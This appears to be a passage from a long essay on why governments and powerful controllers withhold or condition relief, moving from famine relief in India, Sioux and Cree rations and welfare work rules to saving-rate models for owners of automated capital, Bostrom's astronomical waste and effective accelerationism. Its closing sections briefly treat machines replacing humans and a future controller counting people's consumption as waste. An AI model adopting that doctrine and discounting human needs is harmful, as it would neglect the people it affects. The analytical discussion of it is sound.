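Money probably mattered more to Temple than reform did. In British India, the government spent about 83 million rupees on about 700 million person-days of relief, or just under two annas per person-day. At the invented price above, another half-pound of grain would have cost two-thirds of an anna, so the cereal part of Cornish's ration would have raised the cost of feeding a labourer by about a third. During a famine in Bihar in 1873–74, Temple had imported rice on a large scale and few people died, but critics attacked him for extravagance.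 Over the next three years, the government's willingness to pay probably changed more than his views on dependency did.

Yet he also thought that many of the dead were to blame for their own starvation. He described them as beggars infatuated with "the bread of idleness". It is hard to tell whether he believed this beforehand or adopted it to defend the policy.

ThePrint describes the famine wage as part of an "economy of thrift". The economic historian Tirthankar Roy puts more emphasis on colonial governments' limited knowledge and means. Ignorance and weak administration can explain why relief did not reach remote villages, but they explain less well why pay was cut for people already in the camps, where doctors could see how thin they were.

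### The supposed law against private charity

The evidence is poor for an "Anti-Charitable Contributions Act" of 1877, which many popular accounts say threatened people with prison for donating privately to the hungry in India. Such a law would be a clear case of blocking relief, but donors in Britain and its colonies gave about 8.4 million rupees for the famine, and officials helped distribute the money.

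The Dharma Dispatch's *How the British Broke Our Charitable Institutions*, a polemic against British rule, quotes the report that the government's own famine commissioners wrote after the famine. The commissioners wanted private charity to be encouraged when distress began. Once the state was providing relief for everyone who needed it, they wanted officials to discourage handouts to strangers in the street and "if possible" to stop them. They probably would not have written this if donating had already been a crime. The passage shows that they wanted control over other people's gifts, which is a milder way of blocking charity than banning it. Such control would have done great harm wherever the state's own relief fell short.

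### Rations for the Black Hills

In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States promised the Sioux a large reservation that included the Black Hills of Dakota, and agreed that any sale of the land would require the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, which Clow, in *The Sioux Nation and Indian Territory*, sees as the government's incentive to open the hills to settlers. The Sioux and Cheyenne defeated George Custer's troops in June 1876. On 15 August, Congress passed an act that, according to JURIST's *US Congress passed "starve or sell" bill* (2009), cut off funding for the Sioux's food until they gave up the hills.

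A commission under George Manypenny arrived that September with an agreement already written. The commissioners stressed to Sioux leaders that the government no longer had any obligation to feed them, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. Ten percent of adult men signed, according to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). Congress ratified the agreement in 1877 anyway.

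In the agreement that the U.S. Congress ratified, the government promised each person a pound and a half of beef, half a pound of flour and half a pound of corn a day until the Sioux could support themselves. On paper this was far more food than Temple gave his labourers, so thrift does not explain the bargain. The agreement also set conditions meant to reform the Sioux. Children had to attend school once schools were available, and families settled on farmland had to work for their rations. But a government interested only in reform could have set those terms without demanding the Black Hills.

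The land was worth much more than the government admitted. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.5 million plus 5% interest a year since 1877, which comes to more than $100 million even without compounding. The Brinton Museum's *The unraveling of the 1868 Fort Laramie Peace Treaty* (2018) notes that the Sioux have refused the money because they do not accept that they lost the hills.

Cheap food would have made this bargain more attractive to the government, which would have given up less for the same gold. Abundant food does not weaken the motive for imposing such a condition as long as the hungry own something scarce.

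### Hunger and removal in western Canada

The bison herds of the Canadian plains collapsed at the end of the 1870s. The Canadian government had promised help in a famine in Treaty 6, signed in 1876, but some Cree leaders had not accepted a treaty. James Daschuk argues in *Clearing the Plains* (2013) that officials used hunger to make these leaders submit. In 1879 the bands of Mosquito, Moosomin, Thunderchild and Little Pine accepted treaty terms in exchange for rations.

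Several thousand Cree and other people had gathered in the Cypress Hills, near the American border, where they hoped to hold neighbouring reserves. According to an account from the University of Saskatchewan, Edgar Dewdney, the Indian commissioner, tried to break up the settlement by withholding rations from those who stayed. Daschuk holds the prime minister, John A. Macdonald, chiefly responsible. The historian John Tobias blames Dewdney and argues that he feared a concentrated Cree population would in effect govern itself. Tobias reports that in the summer of 1882 Dewdney was displeased with the mounted police for feeding starving people against his orders. The police had food to give, so a total lack of food cannot explain the order.

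The policy was also meant to save money. Shekon Neechie's *Clearing the Plains of Accountability* (2018) cites an instruction to an official named Reed to be "as economical as possible" with rations. Yet in 1880 the government had promised the company building the Pacific railway $25 million and 25 million acres. Food for a few thousand people was a small expense by comparison, and the government valued an orderly, empty corridor for the railway and its settlers much more than the savings on rations.

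Moving to a reserve did not secure enough food either. *An Unsettling Prairie History* (Plummer, 2013) quotes Lawrence Clarke of the Hudson's Bay Company, who wrote in 1880 that reserve Cree near Fort Carlton received "just enough food to keep soul and body together". Some officials cut rations further because they believed people were refusing to work for them. They were following the logic of 1834 in a place where hunters had lost their livelihood and there were few jobs for relief to compete with.

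Daschuk describes the government's attitude as "dominion indifference", which is hard to reconcile with his evidence that officials withheld food on purpose. Shekon Neechie's *Historians and Indigenous Genocide in Saskatchewan* (2018) argues that the deaths were genocide, because the government knew people were starving before it cut off their rations. The phrase "a policy of submission shaped by a policy of starvation" comes from Malcolm Cameron, an opposition MP, and *M.C. Cameron's indictment of Canada's Department of Indian Affairs, 1885-1891* warns against accepting his charges uncritically. The case for deliberate pressure at Cypress Hills does not depend on Cameron, because Tobias and Daschuk both base it on how officials acted.

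### Rations and school attendance

In March 1893, the US Congress authorized the secretary of the interior to withhold rations, clothing and other payments from Native American parents who did not send their children to school. Many of the schools were boarding schools, where staff cut the children's hair, punished them for speaking their own languages and tried to raise them as Christian farmers and servants.

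The text in Senator Rounds' *List of bills that would be repealed by RESPECT Act* shows that Congress was not trying to save on food. When the secretary withheld rations from families under the school attendance rules, he had to credit the value of those rations to their tribe and pay it out once the tribe complied. He also could not apply the rules where there were too few schools. Meanwhile, annual appropriations for Indian schools rose from $20,000 in 1877 to over $2 million in 1893.

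Land may have been a further motive, because many reformers expected families trained to live on small farms to need less of it, and an 1887 law let the government buy the "surplus" for settlers. But the government could take land without educating anyone, and it paid for the schools for decades. Reforming zeal explains the school attendance condition better than it explains any of the others. A richer government would also have found this condition easier to impose, since it could have built more schools and withheld food for longer. Congress repealed the provision on 27 December 2022, according to the U.S. Code.

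## Conditions on welfare in rich democracies

In July 2025, less than three years after repealing the old rule on rations and schooling, Congress passed a law requiring most states to deny Medicaid to many poor adults unless they work, study or volunteer. The United States is far richer than it was in 1893, so such conditions do not simply disappear as a country becomes better able to afford benefits without them. Many of their defenders say that the conditions are good for the people who have to meet them, which would be a reason to keep them however cheap the benefits became.

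### Help and hassle

The American political scientist Lawrence Mead has made the best-known paternalist case. In *Welfare reform and the family*, a 1999 essay published by the Australian Institute of Family Studies, he starts from research showing that most poor adults want to work and support their families. He calls them "dutiful but defeated" because they feel unable to do what they believe in. In his view, they can usually find jobs but lose them by missing shifts or quarrelling with supervisors. He argues that voluntary offers of training or child care therefore change little, while mandatory programmes supply the structure these people lack. He compares this to the way good parents combine support with demands, and calls the mixture "help and hassle".

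The Poor Law commissioners of 1834 made relief unattractive so that labourers would avoid it. Mead, by contrast, wants recipients to live as they already wish to, and he attributes their despair to generations of discrimination rather than blaming them for it. But he doesn't think money alone would be enough: "Poverty would be easy to solve if only resources, and not governance, were required." If he is right, much of the problem would remain even if a trillionaire sent everyone money.

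Mead's evidence was the American welfare reform of the 1990s. The number of families on cash welfare fell by about half in five years, and about two-thirds of those who left were working. A strong economy and larger tax credits for low-paid parents helped produce those results. The economists Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum (2001) attributed more than 60% of the rise in single mothers' employment between 1984 and 1996 to tax changes, mainly the credits.

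Randomized trials give Mead firmer support. In the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies, researchers assigned more than 40,000 people, mostly single mothers, to mandatory programmes or to a control group and followed them for five years. Nearly all of the eleven programmes raised employment and earnings, and the best, in Portland, Oregon, raised earnings by about a quarter. But most participants ended up with little more income than the control group, because they lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages.

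### Reciprocity and the liberal objections

Other defenders think that people who live on their neighbours' taxes owe something in return, whether or not working does them any good. David Green, writing in Britain under Tony Blair, quotes the government's slogan "work for those who can; security for those who cannot". The philosopher John Rawls similarly thought that people who surf all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves. Philippe Van Parijs replied in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) that nobody made the natural resources or much of the other wealth that society inherits, so surfers have a claim to a share too.

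Automation would strengthen Van Parijs's argument. A surfer who lives on the output of robots is not living off anybody's labour, and he cannot refuse a job if there are none. But a controller who cares about reciprocity could still demand military service, childbearing or loyalty in place of work. Stuart White, another philosopher, argues that citizens owe a contribution only where society gives them a fair chance to make one. On that view, the owners of the machines would be entitled to ask very little of people who had lost their jobs to them.

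Liberals also object that the state should not tell competent adults how to live. Defenders answer that a condition is an offer, which people can turn down. That answer is weaker when refusing means going without food or medicine. Ben-Ishai, in *The New Paternalism*, argues that a just state has a duty to foster autonomy and that supervisory programmes are incompatible with it. She also finds gendered assumptions in how these programmes treat paid work and care. A rule that recognizes only paid jobs would class a woman who looks after a disabled parent as idle, even though she is working.

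Mead reports that American voters became more willing to help poor families once more of those families were working, and that governments raised some benefits as a result. If voters will pay only for a programme with conditions, abolishing the conditions might leave recipients with less.

### What motivates people to restrict others

People who impose conditions on a benefit usually also pay for it, so it is hard to tell from political debate whether they mean well. *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) reports an experiment in which people gained nothing by restricting someone else's choices. At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants decided which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months, or €2 today and €12 in six months, or €4 today and €2 in six months. The 303 participants could remove any options as long as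 they left one, or they could send advice instead.

Participants removed the least patient option about a third of the time and the most patient one only 5% of the time. In 65% of the cases where they restricted a menu, they said this made the other person better off, and in about a quarter they said it made the person worse off. About 38% of participants never removed anything.

Few of the Cologne participants were hostile. When the researchers let them raise or lower a stranger's payment by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86% raised it and only nine people lowered it. Zizzo and Oswald's money-burners looked far more malicious. In the decision rule's terms, most of the Cologne participants had a positive w, yet many still withheld an option they could have left in place at no cost to themselves.

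The economists also tested where participants got their ideas of what was good for others, and found that people imposed their own ideals. Among those who restricted others at all, the participants who had been most patient with their own money let others take about €1 less today than the least patient did. If participants had instead wanted to protect strangers from an impatience they regretted in themselves, the least patient would have set the strictest limits.

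They also wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did, so patient participants tended to underestimate how many people their limits would affect. In the most patient quarter, 29.5% made this mistake, compared with 9% in the least patient quarter. A ruler who has spent his life among disciplined and ambitious people could misjudge his subjects in the same way, and sincerely believe that his conditions would trouble hardly anyone.

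Participants were more lenient towards people who said they were happy being impatient than towards those who said they regretted it. This is encouraging for recipients who can make their views heard. The sums were tiny, but participants' choices in the laboratory also predicted which real policies they supported. Light drinkers, for example, were more supportive than heavy drinkers of higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

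### Working for health insurance

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first state to require some Medicaid recipients to work. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work or do approved activities for about 20 hours a week, or show that they were exempt. At first they could report their hours only on a website, which closed every night from nine until seven. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the time a federal judge stopped the requirement in the spring of 2019.

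Benjamin Sommers and other health researchers telephoned low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. They compared the age group subject to Arkansas' Medicaid work requirement with younger and older people in Arkansas and with people of the same age in the other states. Between 2016 and 2018, the share of the target group without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not increase. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arkansas' Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019), this was probably because nearly 97% of the people subject to the requirement already had a job or should have qualified for an exemption.

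*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), the team's follow-up survey of 2,706 people, found no gain in employment after eighteen months either, though people had had another year to find jobs. Most of those who had lost coverage got it back after the court ruling. The court had lifted the penalty by the time of the follow-up, so a lasting requirement might have had more effect.

In 2023, Governor Brian Kemp of Georgia launched Pathways to Coverage, a programme built around a work condition, as an alternative to full Medicaid expansion. *Georgia Helped Inspire the Medicaid Work Rules* (Lumpkins and Whitehead, 2026) describes a 27-year-old man from Jesup who could finally see a doctor regularly and saved more than $1,700 a year on allergy shots. The programme covers just over 20,000 people. *Georgia Spent $110 Million on a Failed Health Experiment* (Parkes, 2026), a newsletter by one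 of Kemp's critics, reports that Kemp had said more than 345,000 could qualify.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that Georgia had spent $54.2 million on administering Pathways since 2021 and $26.1 million on enrollees' care. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Georgia, because the state had to build its computer systems before it could cover anyone, and enrolment has grown since. The federal government paid nearly nine-tenths of the administrative costs.

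The condition still cost Georgia money. Georgia Health Initiative's *Revisiting Medicaid Expansion in Georgia* (2026) explains that the federal government pays 67% of the cost of care under Pathways and would pay 90% under full expansion. For a person whose care costs $6,000 a year, Georgia therefore pays $1,980 instead of $600. *Georgia's Medicaid Math Doesn't Add Up* (Tagami, 2026) summarizes the study's conclusion that expansion would cover more people for less state money. Pathways expires at the end of December unless the federal government renews it.

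### The national rule

The July 2025 law extends the requirement to adults whom states cover under the Medicaid expansion, a group of nearly 20 million in 2025. According to Benefit Bull's *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027* (2026), people aged 19 to 64 must work, train or do community service for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month. Exempt groups include pregnant women, people who are medically frail and parents of children aged 13 or younger.

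States were due to start enforcing Medicaid work requirements by 1 January 2027, but many warned that they would not be ready. On 13 November 2026 the Trump administration offered to let them wait until July before denying anyone coverage. States must say by 11 December whether they will use the extra time, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). About a dozen have said they will, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the rule, but President Trump, who signed it, could veto a repeal.

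Supporters say the Medicaid work rule will keep people from getting benefits they don't deserve and will save $300 billion over ten years. Neither argument depends on Mead's claim that conditions help recipients. The savings depend on people losing coverage. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the rule to leave 5.3 million more Americans uninsured by 2034.

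Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026 for new applicants and in July for existing recipients. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counts at least 1,090 people who lost coverage or could not get it. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% had not sent information the state asked for. The centre blames red tape, but someone who does not work might also ignore the form, so the figure does not show how many of these people qualified. A more telling finding is that 97% of the 2,449 people who kept coverage because they met the activity requirement earned at least $580 a month, which a state can often confirm from wage records without asking them anything.

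Food aid may show how quickly the number of recipients can fall. The same law widened an existing work rule in SNAP, the national programme that helps people buy groceries. Recipients fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than forecasters expected. In Arizona the number fell by half, which officials there blamed on their own difficulties carrying out the new rules.

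### Controlled spending in the Northern Territory

Some governments pay benefits but restrict what recipients can buy with them. In 2007, after an inquiry into the abuse of Aboriginal children, Australia's federal government took control of half of most welfare payments in 73 Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. Recipients could spend that half on food, clothing, rent and other essentials, but not on alcohol, tobacco, pornography or gambling. The policy, called income management, applied to everyone on welfare there, whether or not they had misspent their payments. Parliament suspended the Racial Discrimination Act to allow it.

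One purpose of the scheme was to get more food to children. Officials introduced it community by community over about a year, so Mary-Alice Doyle, Stefanie Schurer and Sven Silburn could compare babies whose mothers were subject to it during pregnancy with babies born in the same places before it arrived. In *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform* (2022), they found that it reduced average birth weight by roughly 100 grams. One likely explanation is that families had trouble accessing their money while the new system was starting. Related research found that school attendance also fell for about five months and then recovered.

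The government was introducing alcohol bans, extra police and child health checks in the same communities, and the staggered start only partly separates the scheme's effects from theirs. The results also reflect the scheme's first months more than how it worked once people were used to it. But Rob Bray and colleagues, who completed a government evaluation of the replacement scheme in 2014, found no substantial evidence that it had changed what people spent their money on or improved their children's lives. Some people who had volunteered for it said it helped them.

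Income management did not save money. The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2013 that running it cost A$6,600 to A$7,900 a year for each person in a remote area, or at least half of what a single unemployed adult received in benefits. The government spent this on top of the benefits themselves, to control how people used them. A desire to economize cannot explain that, but a wish to protect children or a low opinion of Aboriginal parents can.

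### Paying families to send children to school

Conditions on benefits have had their best results in poorer countries. In 1997, Mexico began paying poor rural mothers on condition that their children attended school and the family went to health checks. The government introduced the programme, called Progresa, in 320 randomly chosen villages and delayed it in another 186. In *School Subsidies for the Poor*, T. Paul Schultz (2004) found that the programme raised enrolment among girls who had just finished primary school by nearly 15 percentage points. Dozens of countries have since copied it.

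That comparison cannot separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the money. An administrative accident in Mexico helped researchers separate them, because some families received the payments but not the forms for recording attendance. Alan de Brauw and John Hoddinott (2011) found that children in these families were less likely to go on to secondary school. In a review of 35 studies, Sarah Baird and colleagues (2014) found that programmes that checked attendance and penalized absence had the largest effects on enrolment, though cash without conditions also helped.

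In *Cash or Condition?* (2011), Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler compared the two kinds of payment among unmarried schoolgirls aged 13 to 22 in Zomba, a district of Malawi. They randomly assigned neighbourhoods to three groups. In the first, girls and their parents received about $10 a month between them if the girl attended at least 80% of school days. In the second, they received the money regardless of attendance, and in the third they received nothing.

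After two years, conditional payments had improved schooling more than unconditional cash. Unconditional cash reduced dropout by only 43% as much, and girls who received conditional payments also did better on an English test. But compared with girls who received nothing, unconditional cash cut the share who had married by 44% and the share who had been pregnant by 27%. Conditional payments had no significant effect on either.

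The difference came from girls who left school. If payments required schooling, a girl who dropped out lost her income just when she might need to marry for support, while a girl with unconditional cash could wait. The condition helped girls who could stay in school but took protection away from the others. Which kind of payment was better depends on how one weighs a year of school against avoiding a marriage at sixteen.

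The advantage of unconditional cash did not last. *When the Money Runs Out* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that the cash's effects on marriage and pregnancy had largely disappeared more than two years after the payments stopped. The most durable gains were among girls who had left school before the experiment began and returned because of the conditional payments. They had more education, and they married and had children later. A controller who could afford to pay forever would not have to stop the payments, so the case for unconditional giving is stronger under abundance than it was in Zomba.

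A condition on schooling is also easier to defend than one on adult work, because parents make the decision and the child lives with the result. Even John Stuart Mill, who argued that nobody may be coerced for their own good, made an exception for children.

### When checking costs more than it saves

From July to October 2011, Florida required everyone applying for cash welfare to pass a drug test. Applicants paid for the test, and the state refunded those who passed. *No Savings Are Found From Welfare Drug Tests* (Lizette Alvarez, 2012) reports that 108 of 4,046 applicants failed, most often for marijuana, and that the refunds came to $118,140. The law's opponents calculated that this was $45,780 more than the state saved in benefits. A court halted the tests that October, and judges later ruled that they violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

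Opponents of drug tests often cite that loss, but it depends on a guess about how much each person who failed would otherwise have drawn in benefits. Florida spent about $1,094 in refunds for each person who failed, so the tests saved money if that person would have drawn more than that. The opponents' figures imply only $670. A family of three receiving the maximum payment of $303 a month would have drawn more than $1,094 in under four months. But the $1,094 leaves out staff time, and the children of a parent who failed could still receive benefits through another adult.

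Officials enforcing a work requirement may cut off people who meet it. Suppose a state covers 1,000 people whose care costs $6,000 each a year, and spends $300 a year checking each of them. These figures are invented. Suppose also that 97% of these people are working or exempt, as in Arkansas.

| | Check makes no mistakes | Check also drops 10% of those who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| People removed | 30 | 127 |
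| Spending on care avoided | $180,000 | $762,000 |
| Cost of checking | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Effect on the budget | $120,000 loss | $462,000 gain |

The accurate check loses money because the state spends $10,000 to avoid $6,000 of care for each person it removes. The check covers its cost only if it also cuts off people who were entitled to stay.

If a government knowingly runs the accurate check at a loss, it must want something other than savings. It may hope to encourage work among people who have not yet applied, believe that nobody should receive help without contributing, dislike the people it is removing, or be trying to reassure voters who would otherwise abolish the programme. We cannot tell from the loss alone which of these motives it has. The loss may not even be deliberate, since Florida's legislators could have expected many more applicants to fail, and Georgia's were spending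 mostly federal money.

A government's motive is no easier to identify when a check saves more money than it costs, because a thrifty government and a hostile one would both have reason to keep a confusing form. Better evidence of motive is how officials respond when they learn that they have removed people who qualify. If they mainly want recipients to work, they can use wage records to confirm who already does and ask only the rest for proof. This would cost little, but it would give up most of the savings in the second column.

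## Doctrines that treat present consumption as waste

A controller with a maximizing doctrine believes that every resource should serve one goal without limit, so he counts a claimant's dinner as a loss to that goal. He may have nothing against her, and if he is consistent, he counts his own dinner as a loss too. By contrast, officials who turn away a claimant usually object to something about her, such as that she isn't working or that she belongs to a group they dislike.

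### Diminishing and linear value

The cheap-sharing argument depends on wealth having diminishing value to its owner. But its value is linear for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and thinks the trillionth counts as much as the first. Each unit of wealth is worth as much to them as the last, so they can use any amount.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay on whether people will come to share good values, argues that the very rich will eventually spend most of their money on whichever want diminishes most slowly as they spend more on it. That want may be altruistic, but someone could also want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or keep collecting galaxies because a rival has more. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

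For a patient controller with linear value, the cost c in the decision rule includes what the money could have grown into if invested. The $5 that would keep a person for a year would grow to more than $50 in under six years if he reinvested it at a 50% annual return. In the earlier example, the slightly kind controller valued a year of a stranger's comfort at only $50. After six years he would have the same reason to wait again.

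### How much a patient owner saves

If machines can make everything, including more machines, output rises in proportion to capital, and an owner can keep investing without his returns falling. Johns Hopkins University's *The Rebelo AK Growth Model* gives the standard mathematics of such an economy, and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives the same steady growth for an economy that has automated all work.

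Three numbers determine how much the owner consumes. The return r is what a dollar of capital earns in a year. His impatience ρ is the rate at which he discounts enjoyment because it comes later. The curvature θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to him. When his consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar of it is worth about θ% less. If θ = 1, doubling his consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if θ = 0, that value stays the same however much he consumes.

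Under the best plan, he cannot gain by moving a dollar of consumption from one year to another. Waiting a year earns him r and costs him ρ in impatience, so the worth of an extra dollar has to fall by r − ρ a year to cancel the gain. It does so if his consumption grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/θ. His capital has to grow at the same rate to pay for this, and since capital earns r, he must reinvest this share of his income:

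saving rate = (1 − ρ/r)/θ

With a return of 50% and an impatience of 0.1%, the results depend heavily on the curvature of the utility function. Nicholas Stern used that rate of impatience in his 2006 review of climate change to allow for the chance of human extinction.

| θ | Share saved | Share consumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| 1.2 | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
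| Below 0.998 | No best plan exists | |

Ordinary households are near the top of the table. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses a θ of about 1.5 and a discount rate of 5%. With those values and a 50% return, an owner would consume 40% of his income. Even an extremely patient owner with the same θ would consume a third, so patience alone would not bring consumption close to zero.

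Below θ = 0.998 the formula gives a saving rate above 100%, which is impossible. Acemoglu (2020), in *Economic Growth Lecture 9*, states the general condition that rules out such cases. When value is linear, an owner who plans to spend everything in ten years could do better by spending it in eleven, and better still by spending it in twelve, but if he waits for ever he gets nothing. The economist Tjalling Koopmans found a similar paradox, the "indefinitely postponed splurge", caused by a growing population and a planner who did not discount the future at all. Shiell (2005) describes this paradox and tries to resolve it in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*.

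Real owners would eventually run out of matter and energy. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) shows that when resources are limited, a very patient planner invests until capital reaches its maximum and then consumes at a steady level. The owners would therefore stop postponing consumption eventually, but perhaps long after everyone now alive had died.

Consuming 0.2% of output need not mean hardship for anyone. World output is about $115 trillion a year. If it grew at the pace this saving rate implies, within twenty years 0.2% of it would be $50,000 a year for each of 8.2 billion people. The owner would decide whether they received any of it. Suppose he counted each stranger's enjoyment at one billionth of his own, and their wants diminished in the same way as his as they consumed more. He would then do best to give each of them a billionth of what he spent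 on himself, and together they would get 89% of all consumption.

Few owners are so patient, but those who are may come to own most of the capital. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who started richest and saved most. With a 50% return, an owner who saved 99.8% of his income would overtake one who saved 60% within fifty years, even if he started with a thousandth of the other's fortune. One remedy Trammell considers is to make the rich spend a minimum share each year. American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets annually, but that would hardly slow their growth if they earned 50%.

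### A tribute from the peasants

The Bolsheviks of the 1920s wanted to invest quickly but had little capital. Marx had used "primitive accumulation" to describe how early capitalists got their first capital, by taking it from peasants and colonies. Evgeny Preobrazhensky, a Bolshevik economist, argued in *The New Economics* (1926) that a poor socialist state needed "primitive socialist accumulation". State industry was too small to pay for its own growth, so the state would have to draw on the private economy, which mostly meant the peasants. Preobrazhensky wanted to do this through taxes and prices, charging peasants more for factory goods and paying them less for grain. Nikolai Bukharin replied that prosperous peasants would buy more from state factories, so industry could grow without squeezing them.

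Stalin sided with Bukharin at first, and the party expelled Preobrazhensky in 1927. In July 1928, however, Stalin told the Central Committee that peasants were overpaying for manufactured goods and receiving too little for their crops. He called the difference something like a "tribute" and said the state had to levy it temporarily to keep up the pace of industrialization. Within two years his officials were forcing peasants onto collective farms. The famine that followed killed Ukrainians at much higher rates than others.

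Preobrazhensky and Stalin treated accumulation as a means to an end. They wanted factories so that socialism would survive and people would eventually live better, and Stalin also feared a war. The saving formula shows how people with ordinary values can choose extreme sacrifice if they expect very high returns. With a θ of 1.5 and an impatience of 5%, a planner saves a third of output if he expects a 10% return and 60% if he expects a 50% return.

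The peasants' sacrifice may not even have paid for the factories. Michael Ellman (1975), using figures compiled by the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov, found that agriculture's net contribution to investment did not grow during the first Five-Year Plan. Peasants had slaughtered much of their livestock rather than hand it over, and the state had to send tractors to replace the lost horses.

### The Great Leap Forward

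By official figures, China invested about 25% of its national income in 1957 and 44% in 1959. Mao Zedong wanted to overtake British industry within fifteen years. His government organized peasants into communes, sent tens of millions of people to smelt steel or dig canals, and exported more than four million tons of grain in 1959 while villagers starved.

Yet the Leap's leaders came to treat food consumption as waste only later. In the autumn of 1958, many communal kitchens let people eat as much as they liked, because officials believed reports of record harvests. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap in the summer of 1959, Mao purged him, and local officials learned not to report shortages.

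Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), attribute much of the death toll to how the state collected grain. They found that the countryside as a whole kept enough food that sharing it evenly would have prevented a severe famine. Unusually, more people died in regions that grew more food per head. The government set quotas in advance, took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust the quotas when harvests fell short.

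An invented example shows how such a rule can leave people in a richer county with less grain than people in a poorer one, the reverse of the usual pattern. People in both counties need 220 kilograms each a year. Planners expect harvests of 400 kilograms a person in the richer county and 300 in the poorer one, and they set quotas to take everything above 220, which is 180 and 80 kilograms a person. Both harvests are then a fifth smaller than expected, at 320 and 240 kilograms. After delivering their quotas, people in the richer county have 140 kilograms each and those in the poorer one have 160.

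Better farming would not have saved these people. If the planners had expected twice as much grain and again taken all but 220 kilograms a person of the expected harvest, the same percentage shortfall would have left 60 kilograms a person in the richer county and 100 in the poorer. A planner who takes everything above subsistence leaves no margin for error, and the same percentage error removes more grain when the expected harvest is larger.

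James Kung and Shuo Chen, in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), argue that officials' careers explain differences between provinces better than their beliefs do. Provincial leaders who were alternate members of the Central Committee had much to gain from promotion to full membership, and they took more grain than full members did. Rank alone accounted for about 17% of the excess death rate.

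Both studies weaken a purely ideological account, because an official could have starved a province out of ambition alone, and a sincere Maoist might have starved fewer people. But neither study explains why Beijing invested so much or rewarded officials for taking more grain, choices that doctrine explains better.

### *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom (2003) opens *Astronomical Waste* with an image of suns heating "empty rooms", then calculates what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. If advanced computers could run human minds, the figure is about 10²⁹.

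Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants the largest total of well-being should put safety ahead of speed. The delays that people can affect last for years or decades, which is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers usually use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from failing to expand, rather than the loss from expanding late, according to the entry on the phrase in an online guide to effective altruism.

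People who care mainly about those already alive, or who will exist anyway, have more reason to want new technology soon, because people now living might benefit only if it comes before they die. Bostrom thinks people with this view would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Critics fear what a politician might do with Bostrom's arithmetic, though Bostrom himself does not propose taking anything from the poor. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 polemic by a former supporter of such ideas, quotes the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who is generally sympathetic to them. Häggström imagines a president who learns that an unidentified man in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. If the president took the numbers literally, he might decide to kill everyone in Germany. Elon Musk once shared a link to Bostrom's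 paper with the words "Likely the most important paper ever written", though this is weak evidence that he would follow it to such a conclusion.

Häggström's example involves killing, but the same arithmetic could justify neglect. If every dollar spent on safety slightly raises the chance of reaching the stars, a literal-minded controller could always justify spending a pensioner's rent money on safety instead.

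### Effective accelerationism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, set out effective accelerationism in 2022 with an anonymous co-author. Its followers believe that the laws of thermodynamics favour life and civilizations that are better at capturing and using energy, and that people should speed up this process through free markets and new technology. They measure progress on a scale devised by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Some would not mind if machines took over the task from humans.

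Most adherents expect growth to make everyone richer. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that everyone should reach the energy consumption of people like him, and then a thousand times as much. But he objects to handing out consumption through a universal basic income, whose recipients he compares to zoo animals farmed by the state. He holds that people are meant to be useful and productive. In the decision rule, this objection is a negative and partly paternalistic s, and cheaper provision would not remove it.

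Total energy use is also a poor guide to how people live, since Kardashev's scale counts a watt used in a data centre the same as a watt used to heat a home. Even if physics favours growth in energy use, that is not a reason to promote it.

Bostrom's figures are a strong argument against haste for anyone who accepts linear value. If reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, a one-year delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of permanent failure by one in a billion. Accelerationists reply that delay is also dangerous, because the rules needed to enforce it could put AI in the hands of a few people. If they are right about that, the same arithmetic would be an argument for speed.

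### Would a machine leave Earth its sunlight?

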